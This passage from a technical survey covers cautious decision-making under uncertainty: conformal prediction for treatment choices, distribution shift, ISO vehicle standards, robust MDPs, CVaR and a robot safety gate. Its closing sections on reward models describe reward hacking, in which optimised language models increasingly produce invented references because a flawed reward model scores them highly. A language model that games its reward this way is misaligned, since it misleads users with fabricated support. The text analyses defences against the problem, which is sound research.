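The last row divides the 5% chance of error equally among the 20 tests. The hospital could instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, from most cautious to least, and stop at the first failure. Each test could then use the full 5%, which allows 12 misses.

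### From prediction sets to decisions

A doctor who receives the set {pneumonia, healthy} still has to choose a treatment. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, study decision makers who want a promise about each outcome. A policy $a(x)$ chooses an action, and a certificate $\nu(x)$ states the utility that the action should achieve. The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible while keeping the promise with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

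$$\max_{a,\,\nu}\ \mathbb{E}[\nu(X)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(u(a(X),Y)\ge\nu(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

They prove that an optimal policy always builds a suitable prediction set and picks the action whose worst utility over the labels in the set is highest. Sets are enough because any policy that meets its utility guarantee defines a set for each patient, containing the diagnoses under which the guaranteed utility would be achieved. These sets contain the true diagnosis with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and applying the worst-case rule to them guarantees at least as much utility as the original policy.

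Their main experiment used chest X-rays and these utilities:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only "normal", the rule recommends taking no action, which has a worst-case utility of 10. If the set also contains COVID-19, the worst-case utilities of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule recommends ordering more tests, the action with a value of 4.

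A policy that maximised expected utility took no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced this to below 10% at $\alpha = 0.02$, while average utility fell by less than 5%. But if the only possibilities are "normal" and COVID-19, taking no action maximises expected utility only when the probability of "normal" is above 57%. The network was therefore probably poor at recognising COVID-19, and with a better network the method would have had fewer errors to correct.

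The guarantee applies to value-at-risk, so it does not limit how bad the worst $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes can be. A drug that helps 99% of patients and kills 1% can have an excellent certificate at $\alpha = 0.02$, whereas CVaR would include those deaths.

The promise also holds only on average over all actions. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients get no surgery and 2% of them do worse than promised, while 50 get surgery and 20% of them do worse. The overall failure rate is 2.9%, which satisfies a 5% limit even though the rate for surgery is well above it. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the promise to hold separately for each action. This is harder to calibrate, because changing the prediction sets changes which patients get surgery. The method can also be more cautious than necessary, for instance by choosing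 a safe default for patients near the boundary between two actions.

### When the calibration data no longer apply

Exchangeability fails when the hospital buys a new scanner, so the 999 old X-rays do not determine how often the prediction sets for new X-rays will contain the right diagnosis. Calibrating more carefully on old X-rays would not have helped the earlier network that missed nearly all edema cases in a new collection. Seldonian tests have the same weakness, since $D_2$ also comes from the old scanner.

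Several extensions replace exchangeability with a different assumption. If only the mix of inputs changes, designers can importance-weight the calibration examples, as Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019. As before, this fails for any kind of patient missing from the old data.

If designers can only bound the size of the change, they can calibrate for the worst case over an ambiguity set. Suppose no kind of pneumonia patient will be more than three times as common as before. The miss rate can then at most triple, so a 2% limit at the new hospital requires a 0.67% limit at the old one. Conformal risk control would then allow 5 misses among the 999 calibration patients instead of 19. The old data cannot confirm the assumed factor of three.

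*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the guarantee on expected loss to non-exchangeable data. But no such extension can rule out a high expected loss on a scanner whose images all differ from the old ones, unless it assumes something about those images.

Recalibrating on the new scanner is simpler. With 49 pneumonia patients from that scanner and no misses, the hospital can again guarantee a miss rate of at most 2% on average. It has no guarantee until it has diagnosed those patients by other means, so it could have a radiologist read every new image until then.

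### What two road-vehicle standards require

The car industry has safety standards that explicitly address unknown conditions. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as when a camera works as designed but the software cannot recognise what is in front of the car. According to its introduction, these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

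ISO (2022) treats known and unknown scenarios in separate clauses. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the expected results are validation evidence and an evaluation of the remaining risk. The standard defines an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, and a validation target, which is a value that supports the claim that the criterion is met. One of its example targets is an endurance run of a chosen number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

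A run of test driving without a hazardous event is a zero-failure test. If the acceptance criterion were one hazardous event per 10,000 hours, 95% confidence would require about 30,000 hours without one, assuming a constant rate and test drives that resemble real use. ISO does not include this calculation in its definition or specify the number of hours, and it notes that one criterion may need several targets.

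ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI. According to its introduction, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. For each project, manufacturers instead build a structured case that the AI components are safe enough, called an assurance argument, and re-evaluate it periodically while the cars are in use.

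Neither standard names a learning objective in its published scope, introduction or clause headings, and ISO says the AI document does not focus on the details of specific methods. A manufacturer could therefore train by ERM, DRO or a Seldonian algorithm if it can justify the resulting system. ISO lists both documents as due for revision.

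## Cautious objectives for agents and learned rewards

A statistical test covers the situations in its test data, but an agent (a system that takes a series of actions, such as a robot) determines which situations it meets next through its own decisions. Reinforcement learning trains agents to collect as much reward as possible, and many agents plan with a learned model of what their actions lead to. Such an agent tends to favour actions for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, warn that when unsafe events are scarce in the data, learned models of a robot's dynamics can be too optimistic in unfamiliar regions and classify unsafe actions as safe.

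### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose an agent has tried action A four times and action B nine times, with average rewards of 10 and 8. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 12 for A and 3 for B, so the averages have standard errors of $12/\sqrt4 = 6$ and $3/\sqrt9 = 1$. An agent that picks the action with the highest average reward chooses A. A cautious agent that subtracts one standard error from each average gets 4 for A and 7 for B, so it chooses B. It would also choose B if it subtracted any other multiple of the standard error above 0.4.

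With only two actions and no other information, A is still the better guess, and the cautious agent gives up 2 points on average. The case for caution gets stronger as the number of actions grows. If ten actions are all worth 8 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 6, the highest estimate averages about 17. With a hundred such actions it averages about 23, but in both cases the agent that picks it still gets 8. When decisions come in sequence, the agent also uses the inflated estimate to calculate its estimates for every earlier state from which it could reach that action.

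A Bayesian can correct for this without pessimism. If the prior for actions of this kind has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the updated estimates are 6.0 for A and 7.7 for B. The correction is only as good as the prior, which is hard to justify for actions unlike any the agent has tried.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a sequence of decisions by its states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $r(s,a)$ and probabilities of moving to each next state $s'$. A robust version replaces each transition distribution with a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of plausible ones. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is then the highest total reward that the agent can guarantee in expectation from there, with rewards $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. It satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state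 through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\right]$$

Suppose a short route leads to a goal worth 100 with an estimated probability of 90%, and otherwise to a fall worth 0. A longer route reaches the goal safely but carries a penalty of 15. Ignoring discounting, the short route is worth 90 and the long one 85. If the probability of success could be as low as 70%, the short route has a worst-case value of 70, so an agent that maximises worst-case value takes the long one.

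To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for $V$, calculates the right-hand side for every state, and repeats this with the new values. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that this update is a contraction, as in the ordinary case. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes remove at least 99% of it.

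The method works because the minimum is taken inside the equation, separately for each state and action. This requires rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary can choose the worst distribution for one state and action without affecting its choices elsewhere. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) credits this requirement to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). Löhr and colleagues relied on the same independence in their driving task.

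A rectangular uncertainty set lets the model vary independently in each state, so its worst case may be impossible. Suppose a drone flies at an airspeed of 30 km/h to a point 10 km away and back, in a steady wind of up to 10 km/h along the route. The trip takes at most 45 minutes, with 30 minutes against the wind and 15 minutes with it. The rectangular set also allows a headwind in both directions, which would make the trip 60 minutes. With a 50-minute battery, a robust planner would reject the flight, even though the drone could complete it in any such steady wind.

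Dropping the assumption makes the problem much harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that for general sets, even deciding whether one fixed policy can do worse than a given level may be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. The best policy may also have to depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

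Offline reinforcement learning has to find a good policy from a fixed set of records. A hospital might use it to improve treatment from past cases without experimenting on patients. The records contain little data on treatments that doctors avoided, so the estimates for those treatments are the least reliable, and a planner that maximises the estimate may well choose one of them.

A common remedy subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of recorded trials, $N(s,a)$, grows:

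$$\hat V(s) = \max_a\left[\hat r(s,a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}} + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s')\right]$$

The hats mark estimates from the records, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to make the resulting value of each policy $\pi$ a valid lower bound, $L(\pi)$, on its true value, $V(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest bound and $\pi^*$ is any other policy, then

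$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi^*) \;=\; V(\pi^*) - \big[V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)\big].$$

The chosen policy therefore falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most the gap between the true value of $\pi^*$ and its lower bound. The hospital needs good records of one good way of treating patients, but doesn't need records of every bad one. But if the best treatment hardly appears in the records, its lower bound is very low, and the guarantee only weakly limits how much worse the chosen policy can be.

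*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a lower bound on a whole policy's value from the set of value functions that fit the recorded data, instead of penalising each action separately. This usually requires weaker assumptions than the penalties do. The practical version of the algorithm needs more data than the theoretical one, and the paper leaves benchmark tests to later work.

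### Random returns and uncertain models

The penalty depends on uncertainty about the model, so it shrinks as data accumulate. CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes, so an agent that maximises it remains averse to them however much data it has. Suppose unlimited trials confirm that A is worth 10 on average and B is worth 8. The pessimistic agent now switches to A. But if the rewards are normally distributed, the worst 5% average about −15 for A and 2 for B, so an agent that maximises CVaR at that level still picks B.

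*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) uses boxes of marbles to illustrate the difference between disliking variance and disliking unknown probabilities. One box always pays 0, and the other pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that dislikes variance picks the first box, while one that dislikes only unknown probabilities is indifferent. If the second box's payoffs are unknown, the agent that dislikes unknown probabilities assumes the worst and picks the first box too. Its caution disappears as it learns the payoffs. Grau-Moya and colleagues propose training agents on the disagreement within an ensemble, so that experience determines how cautiously they respond to that disagreement.

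An agent may need both kinds of caution, which is why Löhr and colleagues combined CVaR with a credal set.

### CVaR over a sequence of decisions

A designer can apply CVaR once to the total reward of a whole run (static CVaR) or again at every step (nested CVaR). The nested form fits the Bellman equation easily but can be far too cautious. Suppose each of ten steps independently has a 10% chance of a loss of 1. At the 10% level, nested CVaR counts a loss at every step, for a total of 10, although the probability of ten losses is one in ten billion. Static CVaR is about 2.8, the average loss over the worst 10% of whole runs.

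Static CVaR measures what the designer probably cares about, but it makes the best action depend on the reward accumulated so far. Once the threshold in the CVaR formula is fixed, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and the last decision is between a certain 0 and an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 5. An agent that already has 10 should decline the gamble, because it would add an expected shortfall of 2.5. An agent that has 2 should gamble, because this lowers its expected shortfall from 8 to 6.5. An agent trained on CVaR can therefore take larger risks after a bad start, which designers who wanted a cautious agent may not expect.

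Bäuerle and Ott (2011) showed that adding one number to the state, a running budget that tracks the reward so far, restores a Bellman equation. In their version, all the information about the tail arrives at the end of the run, which makes learning slow. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent credit at each step for the change in its shortfall. They prove that repeated updates converge to the right values from any bounded starting guess, whereas updates with the older equation can converge to zero everywhere. The budget is continuous, so a program has to round it to a grid, and the error depends on how fine the grid is.

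Experiments with CVaR do not always show that the agent became safer. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach goals while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. With a CVaR penalty on violations, the robot reached 448 goals in 100 test runs, compared with 329 with a penalty on the average violation and 239 with no penalty. The average violation cost hardly differed, at 0.05, 0.06 and 0.05 respectively. The robot clearly became better at reaching goals, but these averages are weak evidence that it became safer.

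### Gating a robot's actions

SEVI, the system that Shithil and Liu propose, assesses safety before each action while a robot is learning. A network called the safety critic estimates the risk of a future violation and the epistemic uncertainty in that estimate. If either exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot towards a safer position. People train the recovery policy beforehand by steering the robot away from near-failures.

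Two of the test tasks were simulated (pulling a block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg), and in the third a real robot arm plugged in a USB connector. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run.

| Task | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, risk or uncertainty | Success, risk only | Success, risk or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 234 | 154 | 77% | 81% |
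| Nut | 360 | 310 | 63% | 67% |
| USB | 32 | 15 | 66% | 83% |

Across the three tasks, using both signals reduced unsafe events by 23.5% compared with risk alone and by 31.1% compared with uncertainty alone. The 23.5% mostly reflects the simulated tasks, which had far more events. On the real robot the reduction was 53.1%, but each version had three training sessions of three hours.

Bengs and colleagues object that in evidential learning, a designer's setting determines the level of uncertainty. This matters less here because Shithil and Liu set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, so the critic mainly has to rank actions correctly. Its uncertainty about one region of failures also fell as they trained it on more data from that region.

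The critic still misses many failures. When Shithil and Liu changed the cable layout and added distracting objects, it caught 57% of unsafe USB runs, down from 82% under familiar conditions. An ensemble caught 43%. The recovery policy also learns from the critic's risk estimates, so errors in those estimates can affect both whether the system intervenes and what it does next. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that the system cannot guarantee zero violations.

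### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem with the reward itself. They usually cannot write a formula for a helpful answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict the choices. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the usual objective is

$$\min_r\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m -\ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

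Training a reward model on people's choices between responses is ERM with cross-entropy loss. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 88% and has a loss of 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Any guarantee covers the average loss on comparisons like those in the training data.

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, which changes the distribution of responses that the reward model scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains invented references that make it look well supported, and the reward model scores it above every honest response. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a response, so the reward model can predict 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But if a system generates 16 responses and returns the one with the highest score, 1.6% of its answers will have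 invented references. If it generates 1,000, 63% will.

### Ensemble bounds and closeness penalties

One defence is to train several reward models and use a cautious summary of their scores, such as the lowest. Suppose five models score one response 12, 4, 3, 5 and 11, and another 6, 6, 5, 6 and 7. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6, but taking the lowest score favours the second, because its minimum is 5 rather than 3. Developers have to put the scores on a common scale before combining them. Otherwise, adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt would look like disagreement with the other models, even though it changes neither how that model compares responses nor its training loss.

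The minimum gives no protection against an error that all the models share. If people consistently prefer confident answers, whether or not they are true, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference, because changing the random seed does not change the labels. A false answer might then score 9, 8, 9, 8 and 9, with a minimum of 8. Disagreement between networks was also an unreliable warning in the experiments by Young and by Löhr and colleagues.

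A second defence penalises the language model for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$, as measured by the KL divergence:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \alpha\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

The second formula is the solution. Suppose the invented references raise a response's score by 5 and all other responses score the same. The share of responses with invented references then grows from 0.1% to 0.27% with $\alpha = 5$, to 13% with $\alpha = 1$ and to 96% with $\alpha = 0.5$.

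The KL dual from DRO explains the protection. If the new model stays within a given KL divergence of the original, its average overestimate of the reward is at most the worst case over that KL ball. A divergence limit of 0.1 allows invented references in at most 3.7% of responses, whatever scores the reward model gives, and a limit of 1 allows 22%. However, the penalty also limits real improvements. At $\alpha = 5$, a rare response that is truly 5 points better would grow from 0.1% to only 0.27% of responses.

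Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, combine a closeness penalty with CVaR for models that generate images. They leave the original model unchanged and steer the sampling process to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}(c) + \alpha\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

where $c$ is the cost of an image, $\lambda$ sets the weight on the tail, and $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the steered and original sampling processes. For a fixed CVaR threshold, the solution has the same exponential form as above, so the remaining problem is to search for one number. In tests with Stable Diffusion, Liang and Yu report better results in the tail at a competitive average cost. The method guards against images with high measured costs, though, and an image whose cost the scoring model underestimates does not appear in that tail.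 A language model steered in this way would still produce the invented references, because they score well.

### Robust preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model. It uses the solution above to replace $r(x,y)$ with $\alpha\ln[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)]$ in the comparison loss, and trains the language model on the result. (A term that depends only on the prompt cancels.) Writing $\ell_\pi$ for this loss on one comparison, a distributionally robust version is

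$$\min_\pi\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim Q}\,[\ell_\pi(x,y^+,y^-)].$$

With a KL ball, training gives more weight to comparisons the model gets badly wrong, including any that people labelled carelessly. With known groups of users, group DRO minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss. Suppose 80% of comparisons come from people who prefer the shorter answer 90% of the time, and the rest from people who prefer it 30% of the time. Under ERM, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone would give the shorter answer a 78% probability of being preferred, with a log-loss of 0.38 for the majority and 1.13 for the minority. Group DRO moves the probability to 50%, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. This helps the minority, but the model no longer predicts any preference about length. Letting the prediction depend on the user would serve both groups better.

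These sets protect against changes in who the users are or what they ask. They only reweight existing comparisons, so they do not cover faults that first appear during optimisation, such as invented references that no comparison included.

### Caution and exploration

A pessimistic agent may never collect the data that would correct it. In the example with two actions, the agent avoids A because A has been tried only four times. After 32 more trials, A's standard error would fall to 2. If A's average stayed at 10, its lower bound would be 8, above B's 7, and the agent would switch. But the agent keeps choosing B, so the uncertainty about A remains.

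Methods for exploration reverse the sign of the penalty. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, train an agent on the reward

$$(1-u)\,\hat r(s,a) + u\,E(s,a),$$

where $E$ is the epistemic uncertainty about the action's results and $u$ is its size relative to the maximum. At first the agent mostly seeks what it knows least about, and later it relies on the estimated reward. Ma and Lee prove a limit on the number of steps at which its policy is worse than the best by more than a chosen margin. The limit is close to the lowest possible, but it counts a step that wastes a minute and a step that wrecks the robot equally.

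An agent that plans for the worst case can benefit from learning under some uncertainty sets. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a state that gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a state that gives no reward. The agent does not know which action is which, and it returns to the start after each attempt. If it must ignore its history, its best policy is to choose at random, with a worst-case return of 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If it remembers the first result, it can choose correctly from then on and guarantee 4.29.

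A larger uncertainty set removes this benefit. If each action may also lead to the rewarding state only some of the time, the worst case is that both do so half the time. The agent then has nothing to learn by exploring, and the guarantee falls back to 2.37. If the adversary can choose separately for each action, it can make both lead to the empty state, and the guarantee is 0. Treating the actions as independent makes planning manageable, but it can also make exploration look worthless.

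SEVI's results show that blocking uncertain actions need not slow learning, since the robot's final success rate rose along with its safety. But Shithil and Liu train the critic before the robot starts to practise and keep the thresholds fixed, so a harmless action flagged as unfamiliar will stay blocked unless someone retrains the critic. Designers could let a robot try such actions in simulation, or at low speed with a person ready to stop it.

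Exploration often does less harm with reward models, because a person can read a bad response before any user sees it. When the system picks the best of 1,000 responses, 63% of its answers contain invented references, so a reviewer who checks the references in ten answers will almost certainly find some. The developers can then add comparisons that penalise invented references and retrain the reward model. If reviewers instead judge by appearance, as the original raters did, their new labels will reinforce the error.
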